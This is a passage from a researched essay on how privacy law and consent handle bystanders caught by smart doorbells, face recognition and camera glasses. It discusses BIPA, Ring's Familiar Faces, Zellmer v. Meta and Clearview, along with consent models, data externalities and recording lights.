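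Judge Eumi Lee, by contrast, accepted that recording, transcribing and keeping a private conversation without consent is an injury, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026). Ana could rely on that against a vendor that recorded her, but she would face the same objection as the Gmail users if the vendor only searched her friends' recordings. She could not turn the search off, which should help her seek a court order, but she could not find out which searches had returned her words.

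## What protects the faces and voices of people who never signed up?

The clips of Ana's walk to the clinic are silent, so the recording laws do not apply to them. But a company could use any clip that shows her face clearly to create a biometric identifier, a measurement of the body that can identify her. Illinois and Texas require a company to get a person's consent before it takes such a measurement from her face or voice, even if she has never been its customer.

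### How software recognizes a face

Facebook launched Tag Suggestions, a feature that guessed who was in a photograph, in 2010. According to the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024), the software cropped each face it found in an uploaded photograph, centred and scaled it, and turned it to the front. It then computed a "face signature", a string of numbers representing that image. It compared the signature with face templates, the numbers Facebook stored for users who had switched face recognition on, and searched only among people connected to the uploader. If it found a match, Facebook suggested the name.

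Voice recognition software similarly reduces a few seconds of speech to a list of numbers, called a voiceprint, that comes out much the same each time that person talks.

Face recognition software has to measure strangers' faces too, because it can't tell that a face is a stranger's until it has measured it and found no match. Suppose a Ring owner names eight friends and relatives in Familiar Faces, and 500 people pass her door in a day. To announce the two friends who visit, the software has to measure every face the camera captures clearly, and nearly all of them belong to people she will never name.

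### Illinois and Texas

Illinois lawmakers reasoned that people can change a compromised Social Security number but not their face. The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) requires anyone who wants to collect a person's fingerprint, voiceprint or scan of the eye, hand or face to first tell the person in writing, explain why they are collecting the data and how long they will keep it, and get a written release. The collector must also publish a schedule for destroying the data no later than three years after its last interaction with the person. Even with a written release, the collector may not sell or otherwise profit from the data.

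The act does not cover photographs. A neighbour in Chicago can film Ana and Ring can store the clip, but neither may measure her face without a release.

Under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, people can sue a collector that violates their rights for $1,000 if the violation was negligent, $5,000 if it was intentional or reckless, or their actual losses if those are greater. The Illinois Supreme Court held in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019) that they need not show the scan harmed them. In 2023 it ruled in *Cothron v. White Castle* that every scan was a separate violation, which greatly increased the possible damages.

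Legislators responded in August 2024 by amending the law so that repeatedly collecting the same identifier from the same person by the same method counts as one violation, with at most one recovery. On 1 April 2026, a federal appeals court applied this limit to cases already pending, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026).

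If Familiar Faces ran in Illinois and Ana passed twenty doorbells a day on 250 days a year, she could have claimed 5,000 violations before the amendment, or $5 million for mere negligence. Now she could probably recover only $1,000 from Ring, however many of the pooled doorbells scanned her. Ring's liability would still grow with the number of people scanned, and a million passers-by could together claim $1 billion. Disclosures to each new recipient also count separately, so sharing her template with other companies would cost Ring more.

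Texas also requires notice and consent, though not in writing, before anyone captures a biometric identifier for a commercial purpose. The Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* allows penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, but only the attorney general can seek them. Ana could not sue in Texas, so her protection would depend on an elected official's priorities. Still, in July 2024 Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over Facebook's face recognition, more than twice the $650 million it had paid to settle an Illinois class action.

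Since 1 January 2026, Texas's biometric privacy law has exempted the use of biometric identifiers to train AI, unless somebody uses the system to identify a specific person. It also exempts AI systems meant to prevent or investigate illegal activity. A doorbell company could argue that recognizing faces at the front door prevents crime. That argument is weak for an alert that a friend has arrived, but stronger for a warning about an unfamiliar face.

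### A rule that a doorbell can't obey

An operator that wanted to follow the Illinois act couldn't ask Ana for consent, because it doesn't know her name or address and she is past the door in seconds. A register of people who had agreed wouldn't help, because the doorbell would have to measure her face to check whether she was on it. It also wouldn't be enough if the owner's whole family signed, since the camera would still measure the courier's face. A rule that requires asking first therefore comes close to banning face recognition on any camera that strangers walk past.

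The trial judge in *Zellmer* found this result so unreasonable that he interpreted the act to exclude non-users. He thought lawmakers could not have meant Meta to get consent from "every stranger whose face happened to be caught on camera". The Ninth Circuit rejected his reading. The act protects "a person's or a customer's" data, so it covers people who are not customers, and Illinois courts apply clear wording even when the consequences are harsh.

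Ring told *The Washington Post* that it would not offer Familiar Faces in Illinois, Texas or Portland, Oregon, which restricts private companies' use of face recognition. Neowin also lists Quebec. People in those places are protected even though nobody has asked for their consent.

### The lawsuit over Familiar Faces

Ring launched Familiar Faces in most of the United States in December 2025. On 1 June 2026 Charles Sigwalt, who lives in Virginia, sued Amazon and Ring in federal court in Washington State on behalf of everyone in the country whose face the feature had scanned. He alleges in the original complaint, Hecht Partners' *Sigwalt v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2026), that Ring measured his face without his knowledge when he visited friends and relatives. He also alleges that the software scans every face in view, stores the results on Amazon's servers, and keeps a library of "unfamiliar faces"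 that lets it detect when the same person returns.

Amazon declined to comment on the suit, according to *Amazon's Ring Doorbell Hit With $5 Million Lawsuit Over Facial Recognition Feature* (Prenon, 2026). Neowin reports that Ring says it encrypts the data and deletes unidentified faces after 30 days without recognition and named ones after 180. Sigwalt's lawyers doubt these limits because owners who cancel their subscriptions and later return find their saved profiles still working, but this is evidence about named faces, not about strangers like Sigwalt.

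If matching an unnamed face to an earlier sighting counts as recognition, each match restarts the 30-day limit. Ana passes the same doors every second Thursday, so Ring might never delete her face.

Sigwalt's main difficulty is that Ring withholds the feature in the states whose biometric laws would help him most. He relies instead on general laws against unfair business practices, commercial use of a person's picture, computer crime and intrusion into private affairs. The intrusion claim seems difficult because a visitor on a porch is in plain view, though he can answer that seeing his face is different from measuring it. Virginia's privacy act requires consent for biometric data, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

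Sigwalt also argues that Ring proves it could protect everyone by keeping the feature off in Illinois and Texas. This shows that Ring can switch the feature off by location, but not that Virginia law requires it to. Hagens Berman, a law firm now representing the plaintiffs, lists the case as *Ortega v. Amazon* and notes an amended complaint. The court does not appear to have ruled on the claims.

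### Why Zellmer lost

Clayton Zellmer lost his case even though the Ninth Circuit held that the Illinois act protected him. He had never used Facebook, but his friends uploaded photographs of him, and Tag Suggestions made face signatures from them. The court also had to decide whether a face signature was a biometric identifier. The act's definition lists a "scan of hand or face geometry" without mentioning identification, but the judges reasoned that an identifier must be able to identify somebody.

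A Meta product manager testified in writing that nobody could reverse-engineer a face signature, that Facebook never stored one, and that non-users' faces were anonymous to the company. Zellmer replied that the software could predict age and gender from a signature. The judges said that knowing someone's gender rules out only about half the population, and that Facebook's software had wrongly matched Zellmer to a woman. Because he had no evidence that a signature could identify him, Meta won without a trial.

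The decision interested companies well beyond social media. The law firm Mintz (2024) expected it to give some guidance to providers of alarm cameras. The law professor Eric Goldman (2024), in *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit*, predicted that lawsuits under the Illinois act would slow down a lot if other courts followed the decision. He also noted that the Ninth Circuit, which covers western states, is not the leading authority on an Illinois statute.

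### A template without a name

The Ninth Circuit's reasoning applies poorly to pooled sensing. Facebook compared each signature only with its users' templates and deleted it within a fraction of a second, so it never compared two signatures of the same stranger. An operator linking doorbells would have to store strangers' signatures and compare them with each other. It could then file Ana's route under a label like "person 4117" without turning her signature back into a face.

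Ana would have a better argument than the operator about whether the act applies. The judges approved the reasoning of *Hazlitt v. Apple* (2020), under which the act applies if a scan could identify a person, even if the company never uses it that way. Comparing Ana's stored template with one named photograph of her, perhaps from her employer's website, would link her name to the whole route. The operator could argue that it had identified nobody, since the judges also relied on a dictionary that defines "identify" as ascertaining someone's identity. No court appears to have decided such a case.

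Familiar Faces falls between Tag Suggestions and this pool, since Ring keeps strangers' faces for weeks but keeps each owner's data separate. A doorbell that deleted each stranger's face signature immediately would have a much stronger defence. The Ninth Circuit left open whether making a signature and deleting it almost at once counts as collecting it.

An operator could also avoid both states' laws by tracking Ana across cameras using her gait, body shape or clothing instead of her face. Neither law's list of biometric identifiers includes any of these, and the Illinois act expressly excludes descriptions of height, weight and hair colour.

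### What the Clearview settlements changed

Clearview AI copied billions of photographs from websites, made templates of the faces and sold police a search engine for matching them. Very few people in its database are likely to have known they were there. The American Civil Liberties Union and several community groups sued under the Illinois act in 2020, and Clearview settled in May 2022 after failing to get the case dismissed on free-speech grounds.

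The settlement permanently bars Clearview from giving most private companies and individuals access to its face database anywhere in the United States. For example, an employer in Ohio can't use it to look up a job applicant. The settlement also barred sales to Illinois public bodies, including the police, for five years, until 2027. These limits protect people who have never heard of Clearview, without requiring them to sign or refuse anything.

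Federal agencies and police outside Illinois can still use Clearview's face search. The Illinois act also exempts contractors working for state and local government. The settlement lets Illinois residents ask Clearview to block their faces from search results, but they have to upload a photograph so the software can recognize them. A register of people who refuse face recognition therefore needs their faces, just as a register of people who accept it does.

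A second settlement, which a federal judge in Chicago approved in March 2025, added no restrictions on what Clearview does. It resolved class actions by promising the people in the database a 23% stake in the company, then worth about $52 million, so they now stand to gain if its business grows.

### Face recognition in glasses

Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition in 2021 but has since explored it for its glasses. The ACLU of Massachusetts' *Coalition Letter to Meta Regarding FRT Feature* (2026) objected in April to a planned feature called Name Tag and to "super sensing" glasses with always-on cameras. Biometric Update reported that senators also wrote to Meta, warning that such a feature would effectively end anonymity in public. The Texas attorney general had opened an investigation into the glasses by 21 May, according to EPIC's *Texas AG opens investigation into Meta glasses over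 privacy, biometric concerns* (2026).

In June, *Wired* found code for the unreleased feature in the phone app that works with the glasses (Campbell, 2026, *Wired found code for an unreleased facial recognition feature*). The code could turn faces seen through the glasses into biometric signatures and store unrecognized ones on the phone. It had been in the app since January, while Meta was saying publicly that it had made no final decision (Constantin, 2026, *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*). Meta removed the code a day after *Wired* found it and denied that the two events were related. By October, regulators were moving from warnings to restrictions on wearable cameras (Kimery, 2026, *Australia, Europe and US move to restrict smart glasses over privacy concerns*).

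Storing faces on the phone may help Meta legally. The Atlantic Council asks whether any existing biometric law applies to faceprints that never leave a device. The Illinois act makes no exception for them, and it covers individuals as well as companies, so a wearer in Chicago might herself need Ana's written release. Meta could cite *Barnett v. Apple* (2022), in which an Illinois appeals court held that Apple did not collect the face and fingerprint data that owners kept on their own iPhones. Unlike Ana, though, those owners had chosen to scan themselves. The Texas law probably wouldn't apply to the wearer, because it covers only capture for a commercial purpose, not for remembering names at a party.

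## Can individual consent work when sensing is pooled?

Ring dealt with Illinois's consent rule by switching Familiar Faces off there. An operator that still wanted to pool sensing would need a way for the people around its devices to agree or refuse.

The moral case for consent is strong. The philosopher Heidi Hurd called it "moral magic" because it "turns a trespass into a dinner party". It also lets people with different tastes live differently, so a woman who likes having her evenings summarized by an AI can agree to it while her neighbour declines. Solove's *Murky Consent* (2024) argues that respecting autonomy means leaving people room to choose even when they choose badly, but also that most consent in privacy law is a fiction. He was writing mainly about customers who click through a company's terms, and bystanders aren't shown any terms at all.

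### Thirty recorders in a café

Suppose 30 people in a café each wear a recorder that picks up the whole room, and each needs permission from everyone else. That takes 30 × 29 = 870 permissions. At ten seconds each, collecting them one after another would take almost two and a half hours. The next customer to walk in with a recorder adds 60 permissions, because she needs 30 and 30 people need hers. If the wearers must ask separately about taking notes and about training AI models, all these numbers double.

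Recorders don't have to be common for this to matter. If 2% of people wear one, the chance that at least one of fifty people near Ana does is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If 10% do, the chance is over 99%. Both figures are calculated as if people bought recorders independently, but friends and colleagues often buy the same gadgets, so the recorders would cluster and more groups of fifty would have none.

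A rule that everyone must agree would also stop most recording in a café, even if hardly anyone minded. If each of the 29 other customers has a 95% chance of saying yes, all of them say yes only 23% of the time. At Ana's table, with five other people to ask, the figure is 77%. Banning recorders in cafés may be a good idea, but supporters of a ban should argue for it directly instead of through a consent rule.

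When companies do ask everybody for consent, Solove argues, people face so many requests that they click "accept" to make them go away, so consent becomes less reliable the more the law depends on it. He cites a 2008 estimate that reading privacy notices would take a person about 201 hours a year. The legal scholar Ella Corren has proposed that regulators count this burden on individuals, as they already count the cost of regulation to firms.

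Making each permission broader would cut the number of requests. American law once required a video company to get a customer's consent for each film before disclosing that she had watched it. Netflix lobbied Congress, which changed the rule to allow a single consent covering everything she watches for two years. Solove cites William McGeveran's objection that someone giving blanket consent may not think of the particular films she would rather hide. A café could post a sign saying that customers agree to recorders by coming in. Ana would then agree before she knew who would sit at the next table or what her friends would want to talk about.

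Software could ask for consent instead. Thirty phones could quickly exchange 870 yes-or-no answers without interrupting anyone. But earlier attempts to automate consent on the web failed. P3P, a standard that let browsers compare a site's privacy policy with the user's preferences, fell out of use. So did Do Not Track, a browser setting that let users ask websites not to track them, which neither American nor European authorities enforced. Solove wrote in 2024 that it was too early to judge Global Privacy Control, a newer signal that works through California's privacy law.

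Solove thinks software can easily refuse everything on a person's behalf but will struggle to weigh risks and benefits case by case. That doubt has less force now that AI agents can follow instructions such as "my friends may keep notes for themselves, but nobody may train a model on my voice". But the recorder would still have to receive the agent's answer, follow it, and work out which voice in the room belonged to the person who had refused, perhaps by measuring all of them. A recording light doesn't require identifying anyone, but it only shows Ana that a device is on and gives her no way to send an answer.

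If device makers agreed on a signal and the law enforced it, the number of permissions might no longer be an obstacle. The other difficulties would remain even if asking took no effort.

### Ten cameras left on the street

Suppose each of the twenty camera owners on Ana's route to the clinic independently has a 50% chance of opting out of neighbourhood searches. On average, ten searchable cameras would still capture her, and the chance that none would is (½)²⁰, or about one in a million. Even if each owner had a 90% chance of opting out, there would be an 88% chance that at least one searchable camera remained. The real opt-out rate is probably below 50%, because Search Party is on by default.

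The operator can get a sighting of Ana if any one of the twenty device owners agrees, so she stays out of the pool only if all twenty refuse, and she makes none of those decisions herself.

Individual refusals give some protection. If the doors are 50 metres apart, losing half the cameras widens the average gap to about 100 metres, so the software has more lookalikes to confuse with Ana. One owner's refusal may also matter far more than the others'. If the camera opposite the clinic is off, the pooled data may include her walk but not her visit. But that owner has no way of knowing how much their refusal matters, and Ana doesn't know whom to ask.

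The one-in-a-million figure depends on the owners deciding separately. If they made one decision for the whole street, with the same even chance of opting out, Ana would avoid the pool half the time, even though the average number of cameras that opt out is ten in both cases.

This helps explain why consent works better in the pub. If all six friends wore watches that took notes, and each independently had an even chance of turning hers off, all six would be off on average only one evening in 64. But Ana can ask the whole table at once. She knows who is there, they care what she thinks of them, and she can keep quiet about the clinic if someone says no. She may also find out if a friend breaks the promise. Defenders of consent are right that people have long managed confidences this way, and replacing these understandings with legal rules would probably do worse.

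Knowing the person who asks doesn't always make people free to refuse, though. If an employer asks his cleaner whether she minds the camera in the kitchen, she may say she doesn't, because she needs the job.

### What a flatmate gives away

Ana could persuade everyone to stop recording her and still lose some privacy through what other people reveal about themselves. *Privacy Dependencies* (Barocas and Levy, 2020) describes three ways this happens.

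Some information leaks through social ties. In the best-known case, about 270,000 Facebook users installed an app, and Cambridge Analytica obtained some 87 million profiles through their connections, more than 300 for every person who agreed. The same thing happens on a smaller scale at the pub, where a friend's notes about her own evening contain Ana's news.

An observer can also guess things about Ana from what it knows about people who resemble her. Barocas and Levy also discuss genetic testing, where a company asks one customer for permission even though her DNA reveals a good deal about her relatives.

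People can also give away information about Ana by showing how she differs from them. If careful drivers let an insurer track their cars, the insurer may suspect that anyone who declines drives carelessly. If the other five friends at the pub share records showing they were at work that afternoon, the unattributed clinic appointment in the watch's summary must have been Ana's.

When people across a large population resemble one another, a few who volunteer information can expose the rest. Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, call this the "tyranny of the minority". In their example, Target predicted which customers were pregnant by studying the purchases of a small group who had disclosed their pregnancies through its baby-shower registry. Analysts then looked for the same pattern in the purchases of women who had disclosed nothing.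 The more closely the volunteers represent the whole population, the less other customers protect themselves by refusing to disclose.

When one person's data sharing affects what others can learn about someone else, economists call the effect a data externality. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) uses a model to show how large this effect can be. Each person in the model has a trait that a platform wants to estimate, and her data consist of that trait plus random noise. Leaked information is the amount by which the data reduce the platform's mean squared error (the average squared gap between its estimate and the true value).

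Suppose a platform estimates how late Ana and her flatmate each come home. The trait and the noise each have a variance of 1, and the two women's habits have a correlation of 0.9 because they usually go out together. With no data, the platform's error about Ana is 1.

- The flatmate's data alone reduce it by 0.9² ÷ 2 = 0.405.
- Ana's data alone reduce it by 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5.
- If the platform already has the flatmate's data, an error of 0.595 remains. Adding Ana's data removes another 0.595² ÷ 1.595 = 0.222, for a total of 0.627.

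Ana's refusal therefore protects 0.222 if her flatmate has shared, less than half of the 0.5 it would protect if the flatmate had refused too. The same method works for larger groups in which every pair of people is equally alike.

| Other people who share | They reveal (correlation 0.9) | Ana's refusal protects | They reveal (correlation 0.5) | Ana's refusal protects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
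| 1 | 0.405 | 0.222 | 0.125 | 0.408 |
| 5 | 0.723 | 0.060 | 0.313 | 0.280 |
| 19 | 0.846 | 0.021 | 0.432 | 0.206 |

With nineteen very similar people in the pool, Ana's refusal protects about 2% of what the platform wants to know. At a correlation of 0.5 it protects about a fifth, so refusing protects much more for someone who differs from the people around her. These correlations are assumed, not measured from real devices, and real ones would vary with the trait. Bedtimes in a shared flat may be closely correlated, for example, but medical appointments usually aren't.

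The model also suggests that people will sell their data too cheaply. A platform has to compensate each user, with money or a free service, only for the extra information that her own data reveal. If the two women value their privacy equally, the platform must pay 0.5 units for one woman's data alone, but only 0.222 units each, or 0.444 in total, if both share. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that low prices for data are poor evidence that people don't care about privacy.

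With these numbers, both women would sell even if each valued her privacy at nearly three times what the information was worth to the platform. Each would lose more than she was paid, so both would be better off if they refused together. They could do so if each trusted the other to refuse, because the payment of 0.222 would then be too small to tempt either. In the model, however, the platform can steer them to the outcome it prefers. Everyone in the model can also choose whether to share, which people walking past a doorbell cannot.

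Acemoglu and colleagues propose a way to restore individual choice. Before the platform saw any data, a trusted mediator would remove from the flatmate's data everything that correlated with Ana's trait. With a correlation of 0.9, it would subtract nine-tenths of Ana's reading from her flatmate's. But the mediator needs Ana's reading to do this, so she would have to hand over her data to keep them private, much as Clearview's opt-out requires a photograph. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal also depends on everyone trusting the mediator.

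They also state that the platform would learn as much as before about the people who do share. That can't be true of two people this similar. Only 19% of the variation in the flatmate's habits is independent of Ana's (1 − 0.9²), so data that reveal nothing about Ana can remove at most 0.19 of the uncertainty about the flatmate, compared with 0.5 before. Protecting one of them would therefore remove most of what the platform could learn from the other's data.

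Defenders of consent could reply that other people's freedom requires this. If Ana had to give permission before her flatmate could share the flatmate's own bedtime, Ana could veto her flatmate's decisions about her own life. That reply is persuasive for bedtimes, and for a woman who wants a genetic test despite her brother's objections. It is much weaker for a clip from a neighbour's doorbell, because the clip records Ana and not the neighbour.

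### Uses that nobody foresaw

Solove has studied privacy for more than 25 years and writes that he doesn't know enough to decide whether to use a smart doorbell. To judge the risk properly, he would want to question the company's engineers, read its contracts with other firms, and see its internal assessments. A homeowner installing a doorbell is unlikely to be able to do any of this, and a pedestrian walking past it can't.

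Balkinization (2018), a legal blog, points out that one purpose of analysing large collections of data is to find patterns nobody expected, so a company asking for consent can't fully describe what it is asking for. For example, someone who installed a Ring camera in 2022 could not have considered whether she wanted it to search for dogs, because Ring introduced that feature in 2025.

Much of the harm also comes from combining data. Solove (2013) argues in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* that people can't weigh the risk of giving up one piece of information without knowing what a company will later combine it with. Ana's twenty doorbell clips can form 1,048,555 different combinations of two or more. Nearly all of them would reveal nothing of interest to an operator, but the clip at her front door and the clip at the clinic would together link her name to a medical visit.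 Ana might still reasonably say yes to each neighbour who asked her separately, because the link appears only when the clips are combined.

An operator could avoid this by asking for narrow permission and asking again for each new use. Each new feature would then require another round of requests, which makes the numbers worse. The operator would also need a way to reach everyone in its old footage. Ring can't ask Ana about a clip from last spring unless it has kept track of who she is, and she would probably object to that more than to the search.

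Defenders of consent can fairly point out that people often agree to things with uncertain outcomes, such as surgery. Barocas and Nissenbaum also draw a comparison with medicine, but they stress that before a patient or research volunteer signs a form, experts have already judged that the likely benefit justifies the risk. The signature is only the last of several checks. Websites and devices usually have no equivalent checks, and once a user has agreed, a company can do almost anything with the data.

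Solove similarly proposes treating most privacy consent as "murky", so that it would give a company only weak permission, which regulators could declare invalid. The company would have to obtain consent fairly, avoid uses that people wouldn't reasonably expect, put the interests of the people who consented ahead of its own, and avoid exposing them to unreasonable risk. He would keep a role for consent because, without it, officials would have to decide how everyone may use their own data.

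These duties would help a doorbell camera's owner more than the people it films. A company that must be loyal to whoever consented might conclude that it should serve the homeowner better, perhaps with sharper pictures and longer storage. To help Ana, the duties would have to cover people who never agreed to anything, so her protection would not depend on consent.

Other scholars are more hopeful about parts of the notice-and-consent system. Elvy (2024), in an invited response to Solove, looks for ways to make consent more meaningful. Susser (2019), in *Notice After Notice-and-Consent*, argues that privacy disclosures are valuable even if consent frameworks aren't. For example, Ana might be glad to know that a café allows recorders, even if her only option is to go somewhere else.

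### A tattoo and a stranger

All these difficulties would be easier to resolve if we knew whose permission each use of data required. Viljoen (2021) argues in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* that often no definite list of those people exists, because companies collect data to learn how people relate to one another.

Her main example concerns software that recognizes gang tattoos. In one version, a company trains the software on FBI photographs of prisoners, including Adam, who never agreed to this. Police later use the software to pick out Ben, a stranger with the same tattoo, and detain him. A right to refuse would help both men here, since Adam would probably use it and his picture could not then be used against Ben.

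Viljoen then changes the facts so that Adam has left his gang and regrets joining it. He posts a picture of his tattoo on a website for tattoo enthusiasts and labels it as a gang sign, hoping to help identify other members. The company buys the website and trains its software on the pictures. Adam has consented freely and approves of the result, yet the police still detain Ben. Strengthening Adam's rights would not help Ben, and it makes no difference to Ben whether the picture came from Adam or from somebody else with the same tattoo.

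Viljoen calls Adam's dealings with the company a vertical relation and his connection to Ben a horizontal one. Privacy law mostly governs the vertical relation. She accepts that the effect on Ben is an externality, but she thinks the term is incomplete. A factory would eliminate its smoke if it could do so for free, but a data company would keep its ability to draw conclusions about strangers, because that ability is much of what makes the data worth collecting. The company also loses almost nothing when one person refuses, so individuals have little bargaining power.

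Her account fits some kinds of ambient sensing better than others. It fits better when Meta trains a model on a wearer's picture of Ana, because the model may later interpret pictures of people whom neither of them has met. But an operator that links twenty doorbell clips of Ana wants to know about Ana herself, and the older idea that people have a claim over information about themselves explains quite well what is wrong with that. The problem there is that only the twenty doorbell owners, not Ana, hold the permissions.

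One could also object that Ben's real complaint is against the police, who detained him because of a tattoo, and that courts can handle it without a new theory of data. But a court would hear from Ben only after the stop, and it would probably not ask whether anybody should have built the software.

Viljoen wants democratic institutions, rather than individuals, to decide what data a company may collect and for what purposes. This would suit a street where one joint refusal achieves far more than twenty separate ones. But a majority on Ana's street might vote for the pool, since most people there have no reason to hide a walk to the clinic and may care more about burglars and lost dogs. Viljoen partly answers this by judging data practices by whether they worsen inequality, so a majority's approval would not be enough. Someone would still have to protect the few patients who live on the street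 from their neighbours' vote.

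## Do recording lights and other bystander signals work?

People can't refuse a recording they don't know about, so device makers and legislators have tried to restore consent by making recording visible, usually with a small light. The light helps a bystander only if she notices it, knows what it means, can trust it and can respond. If each condition held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold only about 41% of the time.

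Most of the argument concerns Meta's glasses, which sold more than 7 million pairs in 2025, according to *Newsom agrees smart glasses need privacy rules* (Sataua, 2026). Meta (2026) says that a white light on the frame blinks briefly for a photograph and throughout a video, and that the wearer has no switch to turn it off. Meta points out that phone cameras have no such light.

### Noticing it

In an early study, *Somebody's Watching Me?* (2015), Rebecca Portnoff and colleagues tested whether people noticed a laptop's webcam light come on. Fewer than half did while working on the computer, and only about 5% did when their task didn't involve it. A light on glasses is probably harder to notice, because a laptop's light stays in one place near the user's face, while a light on a stranger's glasses moves and may be across the room.

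*Mind the Gap* surveyed 525 people in China, 293 in the role of bystander and 232 in the role of smart-glasses wearer, about six imagined scenes that included a shopping mall, a hospital and a gym. Only 41% of the bystanders and 35% of the wearers thought the recording light was enough. About 42% of the bystanders said it was too small and easy to overlook, and 39% said bright surroundings would hide it. These are opinions, since nobody had to spot a light on a real face. Only 23% of the people in the wearer role had ever used smart glasses, so most of them were also guessing.

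A sound would be harder to miss, and 72% of the bystanders and 59% of the wearers wanted one. It was less popular in the second part of the study, which interviewed ten experienced wearers and ten specialists in how people use technology. One wearer said a loud voice interrupting him while he took a picture would be awkward. Meta's glasses make a shutter sound for the wearer, but the company considers a sound that bystanders could hear at a distance impractical.

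### Knowing what it means

Before the survey for *Mind the Gap*, the researchers showed participants where the light was and explained what it signalled. Even so, 38% of the bystanders and 44% of the wearers said that it would mean nothing to somebody unfamiliar with it. Meta has begun to teach the public about the light. Kuo (2026), in *Meta Moved Its Capture LED Check From the Start of a Recording*, describes a billboard in Los Angeles that reads "The light lets everyone around you know when you do."

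Someone who learned about the light from the billboard could still misread it when it is off. Meta promises that the light blinks when the wearer captures something "for your gallery". Biometric Update's *AI glasses reveal widening gap between Meta’s privacy safeguards and AI ambitions* notes that this wording doesn't cover every time the glasses process images and sound for an AI service. That would matter for Meta's "super sensing" prototype, which, according to a *Financial Times* report described by Biometric Update, would collect sound continuously and take a picture every few seconds. The wearer could later ask where she had left something or what somebody had told her. Meta executives reportedly considered letting the prototype do this with the light off. Meta has not announced plans to release it.

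Keeping the light on whenever a sensor is working wouldn't solve this. Augmented-reality headsets, which add digital images to the wearer's view, need their cameras all the time to work out where they are (O'Hagan, Saeghe and colleagues, 2022, *Privacy-Enhancing Technology and Everyday Augmented Reality*). The light would never go off, so a bystander would learn nothing from it.

O'Hagan and colleagues therefore surveyed 102 people online about particular headset activities, such as identifying a bystander or estimating their physical state. Few participants knew that headsets could do these things. They strongly wanted to know what a headset was doing, especially when the wearer was a stranger or nobody had asked for their consent beforehand. Whether they expected to be asked depended on the activity and their relationship to the wearer. Most said the survey had made them more worried, so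 their answers may overstate how much people usually care.

A signal could show bystanders what a device is doing. Interviewees for *Mind the Gap* rated one such design, a ring of lights around the camera that is white for video, green for AI processing and orange for a livestream. On a seven-point scale, the experienced wearers rated its privacy protection 5.7 and the specialists rated it 3.9. The specialists worried that the lights would be invisible in daylight and that manufacturers had no common standard, so bystanders would have to learn a new code for every brand.

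### Trusting it

Wearers can get around the recording light. Consumer Reports told California legislators that people were offering to disable it for as little as $60, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Since the second generation of Meta's glasses, the camera won't start if something covers the light. In July 2026, Meta announced an update that also disables the camera if the wearer has damaged the light. Some wearers then covered the light after they had started recording, and an August update made the camera stop when this happens.

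A Meta vice president, Alex Himel, said that only "a tiny minority" try to get around the recording light, and he took their effort as evidence that the safeguards work. Kuo doubts this, because Engadget had reported that a two-dollar sticker could hide the light without the glasses detecting it. He argues that a check the glasses perform on themselves is only as strong as the wearer's reluctance to modify them. An Apple patent application published in August describes an alternative in which a protected chip plays a sound and a separate microphone confirms that it played. This could make tampering much harder, but the sound might still be too quiet for people at the next table to hear.

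Seeing no recording light is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose that one wearer in ten is filming and that a bystander notices a blinking light half the time. If she sees no light, the chance that the wearer is filming falls only from 10% to about 5%. If a fifth of the people filming have hidden their lights, the chance is about 6%. Under these assumptions, tampering adds little to the risk from unnoticed lights.

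But people who hide the light probably include many of the people bystanders most need to know about. The California analysis cites *Wired*'s account of popular social-media channels run by men who wear Meta's glasses to film their attempts to pick up women. Consumer Reports also described a customer who realized during a Brazilian wax that the technician was wearing Meta's glasses. The technician said the glasses weren't recording, but the customer had no way to check.

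### Acting on it

One wearer interviewed for *Mind the Gap* questioned the value of awareness: "I know, but can I stop it?" In the survey, between 52% and 80% of bystanders, depending on the scene, said they would avoid the camera, and between 26% and 51% said they would ask the wearer to stop. In an office meeting, 35% said they would accept the camera, compared with 10% to 15% in the other scenes, perhaps because it is hard to object in front of colleagues. People may well be less assertive in real life than their survey answers suggest.

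Across the six scenes, bystanders wanted significantly more prior consent, and more control over sharing, than wearers were willing to give. The two groups did not differ significantly overall on whether bystanders should be told about a recording. The gaps were widest in the gym scene among strangers.

Signals can also go from the bystander to the device. The interviewees considered an open palm that tells the camera to stop, a badge that means "do not record", an app that broadcasts its owner's preferences, and a service that sends permission requests to the phones of people nearby. The wearers rated the permission service 5.8 out of 7 for protecting privacy and 2.6 for convenience. One imagined having to ask 100 people at a tourist site and missing his picture. Some interviewees thought the palm and the badge unfair because they leave the work to the person being filmed.

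The researchers behind the study propose a different approach for each kind of setting:

- In public places, glasses would show a clear light and could blur strangers' faces when a crowd gathers.
- In places like meeting rooms, they would announce recording aloud and follow preferences that colleagues had set in advance.
- In places like changing rooms, the camera would switch itself off or need permission.

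Switching off by location was the highest-rated of the twelve designs, at 6.8 from the specialists and 6.0 from the wearers. The researchers present the scheme as a framework that nobody has yet built and tested, and it rests partly on the views of twenty people. Interviewees also pointed out that GPS can't tell one floor of a building from another, and a wearer whose battery lasted for four ten-minute videos expected blurring to drain it faster.

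Under this scheme, glasses would stop filming inside Ana's clinic but work as usual on the pavement outside, where a picture of her going in reveals almost as much. Nissenbaum had this problem in mind when she warned against defining contexts by place.

### Making a signal compulsory

Takhshid (2024), in *Wearable AI, Bystander Notice, and the Question of Privacy Frictions*, argues that regulators should require devices to have "privacy frictions", noticeable steps that interrupt a device's smooth operation to alert bystanders and give them a chance to object. If a bystander doesn't object, the law would presume that she consents. Takhshid compares this with contracts packed inside a product's box, which American courts sometimes enforce if the buyer had a reasonable chance to reject them. She accepts that frictions would annoy makers and users, but thinks they are worth the annoyance.

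Takhshid considers today's recording lights inadequate. Bystanders may not be able to see a light from where they stand, and it doesn't help blind people. Takhshid's proposal also protects only the people a device is directed at, which includes Ana when she talks to a friend wearing a recorder, but not a pedestrian in the background of a video.

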